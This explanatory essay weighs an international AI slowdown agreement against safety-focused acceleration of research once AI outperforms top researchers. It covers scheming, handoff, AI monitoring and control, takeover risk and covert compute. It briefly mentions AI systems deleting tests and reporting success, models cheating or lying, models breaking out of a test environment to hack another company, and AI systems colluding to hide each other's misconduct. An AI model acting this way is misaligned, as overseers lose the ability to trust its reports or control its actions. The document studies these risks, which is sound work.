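# After AI outperforms the best human researchers: international governance or safety-focused acceleration of research

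## The question and the two routes

To improve their models, AI companies employ researchers who propose changes to how a model learns, write the code, run experiments on compute (specialised chips and the data centres that house them) and use the results to decide what to try next. AI models already do part of this work. Researchers, company leaders and policy analysts disagree about what should happen once models do all of it better than the best human researchers. Some think that only an agreement between governments, above all the United States and China, could then keep the world safe. Others think that careful developers could reach a good outcome without such an agreement by using the new research capacity for safety work.

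Research labour is scarce today because good researchers take decades to train and can't be copied. A company that has trained an AI model can run as many copies of it as its chips allow. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that systems no more capable than top human experts might also run over 30 times faster than people. At that speed, one copy would do a year of thinking in about twelve days. Experiments would still take chips and time, so research as a whole would speed up by less, but a shortage of researchers would no longer hold it back.

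A developer can put this labour into capabilities (what AI can do) or into safety. Labour put into capabilities compounds, since better models are better researchers. *The Checklist*, an essay on what success at AI safety would involve, considers it plausible that AI able to replace people in any remote job would lead to substantially superhuman systems within a few months or years. The same copies could instead work on safety by looking for hidden flaws in models, designing tests and building defences. Redwood Research expects safety work to benefit more from extra labour, relative to extra chips, than capabilities work does, so its relative cost should fall as AI labour becomes abundant. That expectation isn't based on measurement, and the same essay acknowledges that trustworthiness may instead remain harder to improve than capability.

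AI has not reached this point yet. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote on November 30, 2026 that AI could not yet build its own successor without people, though it might be able to soon (quoted in Lifland, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). Predicted dates for the broader milestone of human-level AI vary widely, partly because definitions differ. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. This 69-year gap is a good reason to define the terms first.

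### The terms

Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines a superhuman AI researcher as AI that can fully automate AI research and development. Despite the name, it only has to be as good as the best human AI researchers, and its further advantage comes from working faster and running as many copies. A company that had one could produce a better model within months without its human research staff.

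Top-expert-dominating AI is broader and is at least as good as the best human experts across nearly all intellectual work. One such system could plan a firm's taxes, draft its contracts and design its products, each as well as the leading specialist. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The strongest chess programs already have that kind of advantage over the world champion, but only at chess.

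Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build better AI models. Amodei describes it as a spectrum. At the mundane end, companies have for years used models to write code that filters training data or to make the arithmetic on their chips more efficient. At the far end, which he calls "full" recursive self-improvement, each model would build its successor with no human intervention or understanding. He thinks it would be dangerous for any company to do this.

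Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its developers or users intend. If a programmer asks an AI model to make a failing program pass its tests, an aligned model fixes the program, while a misaligned one might delete the tests and report success. That failure is easy to spot, so safety researchers worry more about scheming, in which an AI system behaves well while people are watching so that it can pursue other aims later. Good behaviour in a test is then no evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

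A lead is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of its nearest rival. If the rival will match a company's current model in six months, the company could spend five months on safety instead of improving the model and still be ahead.

Handoff is the point at which people leave safety research, and the judgement of its results, to AI systems. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo (2026) gives a small example from his own work, where he let an AI model decide such things as the file structure of his code. He separates handing over decisions from handing over trust. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* describes a decision-handoff as one in which AI systems make decisions on their own, and a trust-handoff as one in which they could do people serious harm and people rely on them not to. A programmer who stops reading his code risks little. Kokotajlo's large-scale example comes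 from *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project, in which many thousands of copies of one system design and align a more powerful successor. If the system only appears loyal, it and its descendants may end up in control of the world.

Redwood Research says a handoff is safe only if the AI systems are not scheming and do good work on open-ended problems where people cannot effectively check the answer, such as how to align the next generation or when to slow down. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* adds that AI systems might later hand decisions back, and advises against dismantling human institutions in the meantime. Decisions can be handed back only if the AI systems deserved the trust people placed in them.

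### The two routes

On the governance route, states make a binding agreement to slow or halt development of more capable AI, and each can verify that the others comply. The agreement gives researchers time to work out, with high confidence, how to build such AI safely. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends such a deal between the United States and China, which would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

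On the research route, safety-focused developers use advanced AI to accelerate safety research and other protective science, such as defences against biological weapons. They try to stay ahead of less careful rivals long enough to make their AI systems trustworthy, and many versions of the route end in a handoff to those systems. The route does not require states to reach an agreement first.

Lifland argues for the governance route because he thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, in his view, so a slowdown of that length would require an agreement. Amodei, as Lifland quotes him, considers a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable and believes that safe AI can be built. Lifland also takes him to think that domestic measures could probably make the risk very small, though he notes that Amodei does not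 say so outright.

The two camps would largely agree on what a good outcome is. AI systems do not take over, no small group of people seizes power, and nearly everyone benefits. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes the opposite, in which AI disempowers humans or causes mass harm, or a few people gain control of countries that are now democracies, perhaps after extreme inequality has split the population into a permanent underclass and overclass.

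They differ in how much of this their plans try to secure. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* sets out the research route for an imaginary responsible developer called Magma, whose only aim is to minimise risks on the scale of a takeover by AI or by humans. It leaves sharing the benefits for afterwards. In Redwood Research's account of handoff, the AI systems stay open to correction by some group of people, or by a structure that people ultimately run, such as part of the US government. That would rule out an AI takeover, but a great deal would then depend on who those people were. On the governance side, 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, covers the concentration of power as well as loss of control, and *AI 2040* includes a "Citizen's Dividend" that passes economic growth on to the average person.

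Supporters of the research route also differ in whether they prefer it outright or only as a fallback. Redwood Research calls more time for safety work "highly preferable" to a rushed handoff, and recommends the rushed handoff only if nobody can secure that time. For people who hold this view, the choice depends mostly on what governments will do. Amodei, by contrast, would not want a halt even if one were possible.

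### Greenblatt's Plans A to E

The routes also overlap. A developer can use AI labour to build verification technology, which makes an agreement easier to reach, and states that have slowed development can use the AI they already have for safety research. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, orders the possibilities by political will, which is roughly how much governments and companies are prepared to give up for safety. Less political will leaves less time for safety work.

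His Plan A, the governance route, needs strong international cooperation. It gives about ten years, with extensive investment in safety and a slow, controlled rise in AI capabilities.

In Plan B, the US government is worried enough to act, but there is no international agreement. The government secures a lead of one to three years, and the project in front uses that time for a concentrated safety effort.

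Plan C depends on the leading developer, which has a lead of two to nine months and uses it to work on misalignment, aiming for a fast handoff that Greenblatt expects may be "janky". *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which restates a later draft by Greenblatt and a colleague, widens the range to one to twelve months and explains how a company should use its lead. The company prepares until AI has roughly tripled the pace of AI research labour. After that, it keeps raising capabilities while getting as much safety work as it can from systems it still treats as possible schemers. It pauses when its AI is just capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research, and uses most of its lead to make those systems trustworthy. Then it hands off the research, keeping some of the lead so that the AI systems also have time to proceed carefully.

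A month of pause yields more safety research when the AI doing the research is more capable, so a company that can pause for only a few months should do so late. But pausing late requires people to first control AI systems capable enough to be dangerous, and following the roadmap means accepting some risk of losing control along the way. Even at the end, the roadmap would not provide a high degree of safety. According to the roadmap itself, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome.

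In Plan D, the company's leadership has not committed to the safety effort. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay by the head of a think tank, describes this as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to put safety measures in place. They have a limited share of the compute and almost no lead time for safety work, because they cannot stop their employer from training more capable systems. They try to get useful safety research out of the AI they have and to prepare a handoff that is at least plausibly safe. In Plan E, there is no such team and almost nobody is making a dedicated effort, so the sensible thing to work on is political will.

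Greenblatt gives a probability of AI takeover for a world at each level. In 2025 his estimates were about 7% for Plan A, 45% for Plan D and 75% for Plan E. *The current bottleneck is political will* reports that by July 2026 his estimate for Plan A had risen to about 19%, even assuming a near-ideal version of the plan, while Plan D stayed at 45%. Moving from Plan D to Plan A would therefore cut the risk by 58%, compared with 84% on the earlier estimates. The newer estimates are for the AI Futures Project's plans, which reuse Greenblatt's letters with somewhat different contents, so the two sets may not measure quite the same thing. In the Project's version, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*, Plan B means sabotaging China's programme, Plan D is a race at full speed and a new Plan S is an indefinite halt.

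All of these numbers are one researcher's judgements, and the ordering of the plans is easier to believe than the percentages. Greenblatt has a good forecasting record. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, reports that Greenblatt came second among 413 entries for the accuracy of his AI forecasts in 2025. But a year of forecasts about AI progress cannot test a probability of takeover, because there are no past cases to count. The roadmap's remark about Plan C is also hard to reconcile with the percentages. If Plan C is safer than Plan D, its risk should be below 45%, which is low for the most likely result unless the remaining outcomes are split several ways.

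People who accept the numbers still give opposite advice. Greenblatt concluded in 2025 that most effort should go into Plans C and D, which means focusing on the staff and leaders of AI companies. *The current bottleneck is political will* concludes that advocates should try to move the world up the scale, and criticizes the framework for treating political will as fixed. Suppose the world is otherwise certain to be in Plan D. On the 2025 figures, a campaign that creates a 1% chance of moving it to Plan A removes 0.38 percentage points of risk. Safety work inside the companies would reduce risk by the same amount if it lowered the risk under Plan D from 45% to about 44.6%. The better choice therefore depends on how much advocacy can raise the chance of Plan A and how much technical work can lower the risk under Plan D. The scale doesn't include estimates of either.

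### Where the positions part

Six questions account for most of the disagreement.

- Can people trust safety research that AI systems have done? The research route needs good work on exactly the problems where people find it hardest to check the answer.
- How much time would a leading developer have, and how much does safety need? Plan C offers months, and Lifland thinks the job takes many years.
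- Could rival governments make an agreement and keep it? If they could not, the ten years of Plan A are not available to anyone.
- Would solving alignment be enough? An AI system that does precisely what its owner intends could still help that owner seize power.
- Do careful developers hold back when competitors are close? The roadmap's authors expect companies to behave much less reasonably than Plan C asks of them.
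- What would delay cost? Amodei points to the great benefits of AI and to the danger that authoritarian states build it first, and a long slowdown would have to be worth both.

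## The case for an international agreement

The argument for the governance route compares the time that safety work would need with the lead that any one developer has.

1. Making superintelligence safe will take many years.
2. No company or country is that far ahead of its nearest rival.
3. A developer that slows down alone will therefore lose its lead before it finishes the work, and a less careful rival may build superintelligence first.
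4. So the rivals have to slow down together, under an agreement that lets each check on the others.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. With leads this short, the case for an agreement would hold even if estimates of the time needed for safety were several times too high. It fails if safety takes only months, or if a country can gain time another way, such as by sabotaging its rivals.

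The argument also assumes that superintelligence is possible and fairly near. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the AI Futures Project's scenario implausible because he doubts that superintelligence would bring almost unlimited power. Mowshowitz disagrees with Lee but accepts that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose such a deal.

### How much time safety needs

Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, thinks a few months would probably not be enough. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. When 80,000 Hours asked him why developers couldn't keep fixing such problems as they appeared, he replied that a scheming system's failures might stay hidden until it was too late to correct them.

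He also expects delays to add up. There may be several changes of method between today's models and superintelligence, each with many training runs, and developers may have to stop and restart some of those runs. Safety measures may also take time to carry out.

Kokotajlo doubts that even a decade would be enough if people did all the research. He finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking 100 times faster than people, would finish the work in a few years. He bases this estimate on judgement rather than calculation, and it depends on AI doing most of the research, as safety-focused acceleration also does. He wants the decade partly because developers would first have to build trustworthy AI researchers.

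Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Their case depends almost entirely on how hard alignment is. Training sets the values of hundreds of billions of numbers inside a model, and nobody can edit those numbers to give the model a chosen goal or use them to predict how it will act in a new situation. Developers have also failed at easier problems. When Scher and his colleagues wrote in late 2025, users could still trick leading models into giving answers developers had tried to block, and the models sometimes cheated at tasks or lied.

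Because nobody knows how long alignment will take, the MIRI researchers want governments to prepare for a halt lasting decades, which leaders could shorten if the problem proved easier. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might still be too short.

Supporters of an agreement also make an argument that doesn't depend on alignment being very hard. Many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, and the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely. But the 10% figure is an opinion, whereas engineers can estimate accident rates from how often parts fail. A halt also has its own dangers, so judging whether it is justified requires estimating how much it would reduce the risk, as well as how large the risk is.

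Lifland's case for a treaty depends more on the short American lead than MIRI's does, because the MIRI researchers would still need somebody to stop the leader even if the lead were much longer.

Some supporters want an agreement for reasons besides alignment. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, count authoritarian lock-in and war between great powers among the dangers of the present course. They favour building an "Off Switch", the means to restrict dangerous AI everywhere, and then using it to halt development.

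### AI 2040, step by step

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year story of a slowdown that it calls a recommendation, "not a prediction". The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of it, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the American government in the story makes only good decisions, while every other country follows its own interests, including by trying to thwart the United States.

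80,000 Hours reports that the authors put the chance that governments will adopt something like Plan A at 5–20%. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they do. He told Axios' *First look* (2026) that it is still good to recommend the right policy to people who probably won't listen. Mixing advice with realism makes the scenario harder to judge. Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts, objected that readers can't easily tell which events are goals and which are there to make the story believable. Mowshowitz says many readers shared this complaint.

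In the scenario, a series of alarming AI models has led the American government to conclude by the late 2020s that it can't control events while the race continues. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* places the decision to seek a deal, and the deal itself, in the scenario's chapters for 2029 to 2031. China agrees because it shares many of the same fears, and because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie.

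In the AI 2040 scenario, each government regulates its own companies and can see what the others are doing, but there is no single global regulator. Kokotajlo compares this to American and Soviet officials planning the war against Germany together, in constant contact but without much trust. In *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, one of the scenario's authors tells a critic that beyond a few fixed commitments, countries would have to "muddle through" case by case.

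Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them. The two governments would order these firms to supply only licensed customers, and send inspectors to check. They would then look for the chips already in use. Most of these sit in data centres too large to hide, and sales records would lead to many of the others. The project estimates that governments could find 98.5% of them. Each country would move its chips into licensed data centres, where the other's auditors could see what the chips are doing. Astral Codex Ten puts the necessary monitoring technology one to two years away, while Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, stresses that the project itself admits many essential systems don't exist yet.

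Under a rising limit, companies may keep improving their models up to a ceiling on capabilities, which both governments raise at the same rate. The improvement comes mostly from more compute, because better algorithms, unlike data centres, can leak to developers working in secret. The project also thinks that large models which reason in readable text are easier to oversee than smaller models with cleverer internal methods.

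Under the agreement, companies would publish how they train their models and what their research data centres are working on. Data centres that serve customers would stay private, and so would the models' weights, the numbers produced by training that anyone would need to run a copy. Kokotajlo wants outsiders to be able to "check the AI company's homework", as he put it to Axios. They could catch unsafe practices and see what values a company was training into its models. Companies would also have less reason to race for discoveries they had to publish.

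Plan A is meant to prevent any company or government from having a monopoly on advanced AI. Open research lets other companies and countries catch up, and they acquire chips as well. In Tom Davidson's critique for Forethought, *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the American share of the world's AI compute falls from about 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20% and everyone else's from 12% to 45%. Davidson worries that if the deal collapsed, China would be much better placed to win the race that followed.

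Kokotajlo told Semafor that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers", and the economy in their scenario still grows very fast. Governments limit growth to one doubling a year and fund the Citizen's Dividend by selling permits for new compute. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs.

**Threats to destroy compute.** If the deal broke down in the mid-2030s, everyone would have far more chips than at the start. To prevent a faster race, each country makes sure its rival could destroy its new data centres. The United States builds its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them without attacking American soil, and China builds its own in Canada. The chips also stop working unless they receive regular encrypted messages from the rival country. Each country keeps some compute outside this arrangement, in proportion to what it held before the deal, so a breakdown should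 return them to roughly the old balance.

In 2035 the countries stop raising the ceiling on AI capabilities and pause at top-expert-dominating AI. The scenario sets the pause at this level on the view that people could still contain such AI even if it were misaligned. The AI systems run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Systems from other companies and countries watch everything they do and report anything suspicious to people. Security teams keep trying to break these defences, which would not be enough to contain a superintelligence.

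Researchers then use the AI systems for alignment research. They first check whether the systems do honest work. Once satisfied, they use vast numbers of them to look for alignment methods that would also work on superintelligence. One hope is a new kind of AI whose good conduct people could prove mathematically. If alignment remains unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely.

In the Astral Codex Ten scenario, people around 2040 trust their AI systems enough to give them the final say over decisions such as launching nuclear weapons, though elected leaders and governments still make policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, but Scott Alexander says he chose that speed for the story's convenience. If trustworthy AI systems said they needed until 2100 to be sure, he would give them that long.

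Plan A also ends in a handoff, and AI does most of the safety research that leads to it. Under the agreement, though, researchers have years to test their AI systems, rivals aren't about to overtake them, and they can stop if the results are bad. A company following Greenblatt's Plan C would have only a few months to decide whether to make the handoff.

### The agreement drafted at MIRI

Scher and colleagues at MIRI would stop much earlier. In November 2025 they published a full draft treaty with a commentary on its main articles. A month before, tens of thousands of people had signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be safe. The draft treaty sets out how such a ban could work, and is a detailed example of Plan S, the shutdown option in the AI Futures Project's scenario.

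Countries that joined would promise not to develop superintelligence or allow work that materially advances towards it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test for that capability, so the practical limits apply to training. These limits are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform.

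| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval, monitoring and methods from an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit. Companies could keep running R1 and other existing models, but nobody could train a new model at that scale.

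Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full rated speed, they would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a hidden cluster of that size would be a poor way to break the ban. But they would pass 10²² operations in about a week, so the limit on cluster size does much less to enforce the rules on medium-sized training.

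Restrictions on research are the most unusual part of the proposed agreement. The paper calls them normally a bad idea, but proposes them because better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of capability, by about a factor of three each year if past trends continue. After five years at that rate, training a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take 1/243 as much, or about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Anyone with 16 H100s could then train it in three days without approval.

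Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave about two years' worth of improvement at once. The proposal estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research it would ban. Governments would monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Specialised uses of AI, such as self-driving cars, would stay legal.

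An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. As drafted, it could act only if both agreed, so it couldn't act against either country without that country's consent. Each could also veto decisions of the technical body that ran the inspections. Both governments would therefore rely heavily on their own intelligence about each other, which the draft encourages them to gather. Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members could start with diplomacy and sanctions and then disrupt the project by other means.

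The proposed halt has no end date. The suggested conditions for lifting it are that alignment researchers have been solving relevant problems for years and agree on methods that work for superintelligence, that controls on misuse are strong, and that a cautious, internationally monitored project is ready to take over development.

The agreement's proponents concede that the world would give up useful AI capabilities in the meantime and that the United States would give up its technological lead. They also accept that industry and investors would lose money, inspections might expose secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers to track chips and researchers. They respond to the concern about abuse by arguing that the present race could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Because they recognize that no government currently has the will to sign, they propose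 building up to the agreement in stages, beginning with transparency measures.

### Would a halt last?

The two groups are on good terms. Kokotajlo and his colleague Thomas Larsen gave feedback on the MIRI draft, and Nate Soares of MIRI called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen. They disagree mainly about what to do with the time.

The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to a shutdown but thinks it would be unstable. Astral Codex Ten cites New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If an AI agreement is likely to fail after a few decades at most, the countries should achieve what they want within one or two decades. The Citizen's Dividend also gives people a reason to support the AI agreement.

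The MIRI draft takes as a model the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea built them after leaving. Scher and colleagues say that superintelligence must not be built even once. The comparison is weaker still because the treaty lets the United States, Russia and China keep their weapons, while an AI agreement would bind the countries with the most to gain from cheating, as New START did.

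If Plan A collapses, AI could progress much faster than it would have without the deal. Davidson estimates that the world's compute will grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes runaway AI progress about five times faster. On these estimates, progress would be 25 times faster than without the deal if it broke down in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it broke down in 2040. Changes that would have taken a year could take two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second.

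The proposal relies on the threat of destruction to deter cheating. Forethought doubts that this would work, mainly because a government might not carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence succeeds when nobody strikes, but under this agreement a country that discovers cheating has to strike, knowing that it will lose its own data centres in return and perhaps most of its new factories and robots.

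How much this matters depends on how dangerous the race already was. If it was 99% likely to end in extinction, speeding it up adds little risk. If the risk was 10% and a shortage of compute would have kept progress slow, the deal could make things much worse. Compute might also build up under the MIRI agreement, because it would track new chips and let existing ones run, but there would be no steady publication of better algorithms to run on them.

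Soares has a different objection to Plan A. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, he says he expects people working with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers and to press on when they should back off. Soares thinks Plan A could still help if it produced evidence that frightened leaders into a full halt. Under the MIRI plan, researchers could use only AI of roughly today's ability. They wouldn't have to rely on more capable systems that might deceive them, but they would probably have to wait longer, and the treaty would have to last the whole time.

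Mowshowitz observes that Plan A is the right choice only if alignment is too hard to solve in a race but easy enough to solve before the deal collapses. A halt would require the deal to last longer than Plan A does, unless people can solve alignment faster without advanced AI than with it.

### Secret work on algorithms

Both groups expect that somebody may cheat. *Additional research for Plan A* discusses an estimate that a Chinese effort that began hiding chips a year before the deal could probably obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear proof. The upper end would be more than a million H100s. Alexander reports the project's calculation that a covert effort with the missing 1.5% would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage.

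A reader asked what would stop a covert project from using algorithms that the legal companies had published but weren't allowed to use. The scenario's defenders replied that algorithms do spread to covert projects but compute doesn't, so Plan A restricts progress in algorithms and raises capabilities through compute. The legal projects have so many more chips that a covert one can't keep up.

The MIRI researchers think the danger from unmonitored chips depends on their absolute number, not their share of the world's total. If a million chips are enough to train a superintelligence, a covert project with that many is dangerous even if the legal projects have a hundred million. Better algorithms also make every hidden chip more useful, so the MIRI researchers would try to stop the research itself. Publishing all of it, as Plan A requires, would save a covert project from having to do some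 of that research.

If a halt kept legal AI at today's level, even a slow covert project would eventually have the most capable AI in the world, and nobody would have anything comparable to defend with. Under Plan A, the covert project would face billions of expert-level AI systems belonging to other people. Whether a halt or Plan A is worse in this respect depends on whether those systems could resist a superintelligence. If they couldn't, having less compute than others would only delay the covert project, and MIRI would be right to worry about the absolute amount of compute it has.

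Neither group has good evidence about how well its restrictions on research would work. The threefold yearly improvement comes from a period when companies spent heavily on the largest data centres they could build, and a few hidden researchers with limited chips might progress much more slowly. *Additional research for Plan A* says that the project's members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

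### Dismantling the chip supply chain

Some supporters of a halt would go further and destroy the chips, along with the factories and machines that make them. A government that wanted to cheat would first have to rebuild the industry. Scher and colleagues think that could take a decade or more, which would give other countries plenty of time to notice and intervene. If the chips still existed, a government that openly abandoned the agreement might build superintelligence quickly.

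They nevertheless chose to keep the chips, because people could then go on using existing AI and governments would be more likely to accept the agreement. They are optimistic that inspections and a firm willingness to enforce the rules would be enough, but admit they may not have struck the best balance.

Another objection to dismantling is strategic. In a world with few advanced chips, a modest hidden stock would be worth far more to its owner than under Plan A. But hidden chips wear out and would be hard to replace. A covert project would also have few robots or automated factories to take over, and building its own would be hard to conceal.

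Davidson suggests leaving existing chips alone but banning new data centres and chip factories, and letting AI improve slowly through better software. This would prevent a build-up of computing power that could later fuel rapid AI progress. But it would give up the safety advantages that Plan A attributes to larger models with readable reasoning, and software can leak to covert projects. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but argues for starting with the hardware limit because it is easier to reverse. Governments could build more compute later, but to remove it they would have to persuade people to destroy much of the economy. *Additional research for Plan A* lists this version as worth working out in detail, and says it would be easier to enforce than the published plan.

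### Starting before AI automates research

Everyone discussed here wants the agreement in place before AI can do the work of the best human researchers. The MIRI draft restricts training but lets people run the models they already have. Scher and colleagues warn that this would no longer be enough once a model could automate much of AI research, because anyone running it could use it to find better algorithms. Governments would then have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which would require far more intrusive inspections. The MIRI researchers also doubt that developers can tell in advance when a dangerous capability will appear, so they would set the limit well below the level at which Plan A pauses.

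In *AI 2040*, the deal begins about a year before AI can fully automate coding. *Additional research for Plan A*, by a member of the project, says that starting earlier would be even better, and that covert projects would be much more worrying if governments waited until AI was already speeding up its own development. The author also expects political support to grow as the effects of AI become more obvious, so governments may be most willing to sign an agreement when it is hardest to enforce.

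## The case for safety-focused developers accelerating research

Supporters of the research route think governments may not sign such an agreement in time. Several companies might then be within months of automating research. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described two risks that the most careful company would face. It takes an "action risk" if it builds powerful AI, which may be misaligned, and an "inaction risk" if it holds back, because somebody less careful may build it first.

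A careful company that stays at the frontier gets the most capable AI before outsiders do and can decide what that AI works on. Joshua Clymer, who wrote Redwood Research's plan for the imaginary developer Magma, gives the example of AI making safety research ten times faster for eight months. Researchers working without AI would need a halt of more than six years to make the same progress. Nobody has measured a tenfold speed-up in safety research, but the example shows how a lead of a few months might be enough.

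Clymer's plan also only requires the company to build an AI researcher that will take over the work of making superintelligence safe and finish it as well as the company's own staff could have.

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, better AI speeds up the research that makes AI more capable. In the other, developers use AI they can safely control to improve safety, which lets them safely build more capable AI and use it for further safety research. If only capabilities research can use AI labour, Carlsmith expects AI to outgrow human control quickly unless there is a long slowdown. He doubts that the world will manage a lasting global pause, so he thinks people who would rely only on a pause bear a heavy burden of proof. He still wants as much restraint as possible, because safety research would need time even with AI doing much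 of it.

Some researchers think the safety loop can't start. Connor Leahy and his co-authors, whom Carlsmith quotes, argued in 2024 that developers must solve alignment before they can safely use AI to work on it. Carlsmith believes MIRI's leaders also doubt that people are intelligent enough to solve it themselves, and that they would enhance human intelligence first, for example by uploading minds to computers. The research route needs AI that is too weak or too well guarded to do serious harm, so that people can use it safely before they have solved alignment.

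### From Magma to Superalignment

Karnofsky worked through the problem in 2022 using his own version of Magma, a hypothetical AI company named by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The company expects to be able to build world-changing AI within a year. It then has six months to two years to take precautions before anyone else is likely to deploy something similar.

Much of Karnofsky's account concerns how Magma could supervise AI systems when its staff can't fully follow their work. He centrally proposes having AI systems check one another. Magma could reward one system for exposing another's lies, and that system might notice tricks that people would miss. But the systems could collude, each overlooking the other's misconduct in return for a later benefit. When two systems disagreed, people might be unable to tell which was honest. He also suggested audits in which staff spend a hundred times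 the usual effort on code that has already passed as safe. He had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover in this scenario below 10% or above 90%.

In 2023 Karnofsky proposed what he called a playbook instead of a single plan, with four parts: alignment research, safety standards with monitoring, successful but careful AI companies, and security against theft. He thought that modest progress on any of them would improve the odds, and that a large enough success on one of the first three might be enough even if the others went badly. For example, a careful company with a lead of several months could have AI do huge amounts of alignment research. If that failed, it could use the same AI to produce convincing evidence of the danger.

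Karnofsky thought helping AI companies was the trickiest part of the playbook and had the most potential for harm. Until AI is dangerous, a company can nearly always argue that it must move fast now to have influence later. He disclosed that his wife was the president and a co-founder of Anthropic and owned significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

OpenAI adopted a version of the idea in July 2023. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI would then run this researcher on vast amounts of compute and use it to align increasingly capable systems, up to superintelligence. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview with one of the team's two leaders, the host summed up the plan as building one trustworthy AI researcher and letting it solve the rest of the problem.

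The team had three ways of making that researcher trustworthy:

- During training, other AI systems would help people judge work that was too difficult for them to judge alone.
- Researchers would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model.
- They would deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether their tests caught them.

OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then. To count as a success, the team would also have to convince other safety researchers that its solution worked.

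OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, after both leaders had left. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received close to 20%. OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. The promise was vague, and according to one source it could have meant 5% a year for four years, or very little until the last year. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions, but Jan Leike, who co-led the team, also said publicly that it had sometimes struggled to get compute.

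The team of about 25 people published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. It never built the automated researcher, so what happened to the team is not evidence about whether one would work. But the research route depends on a company putting most of its AI labour into safety when that labour is most valuable for other things, and OpenAI apparently failed to deliver a much smaller share when much less was at stake.

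OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher, partly because such a system could also work on alignment and build defences against dangerous AI. But the company acknowledges that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that it cannot assume safety research will keep pace with capabilities.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution in an essay the company published the same month. He promised that OpenAI would keep looking for technical solutions, build defensive systems and stop scaling up its models when necessary. But he also wrote that "broader interventions are required", in a passage quoted in the forum post *Jakub Pachocki, Chief Scientist at OpenAI*. According to *An Alien Mind*, a commentary on the essay, he is ultimately counting on automated alignment researchers.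 Fortune (2026) reports a similar division in the field, where many safety experts fear recursive self-improvement while some people hope it will bring a breakthrough in alignment.

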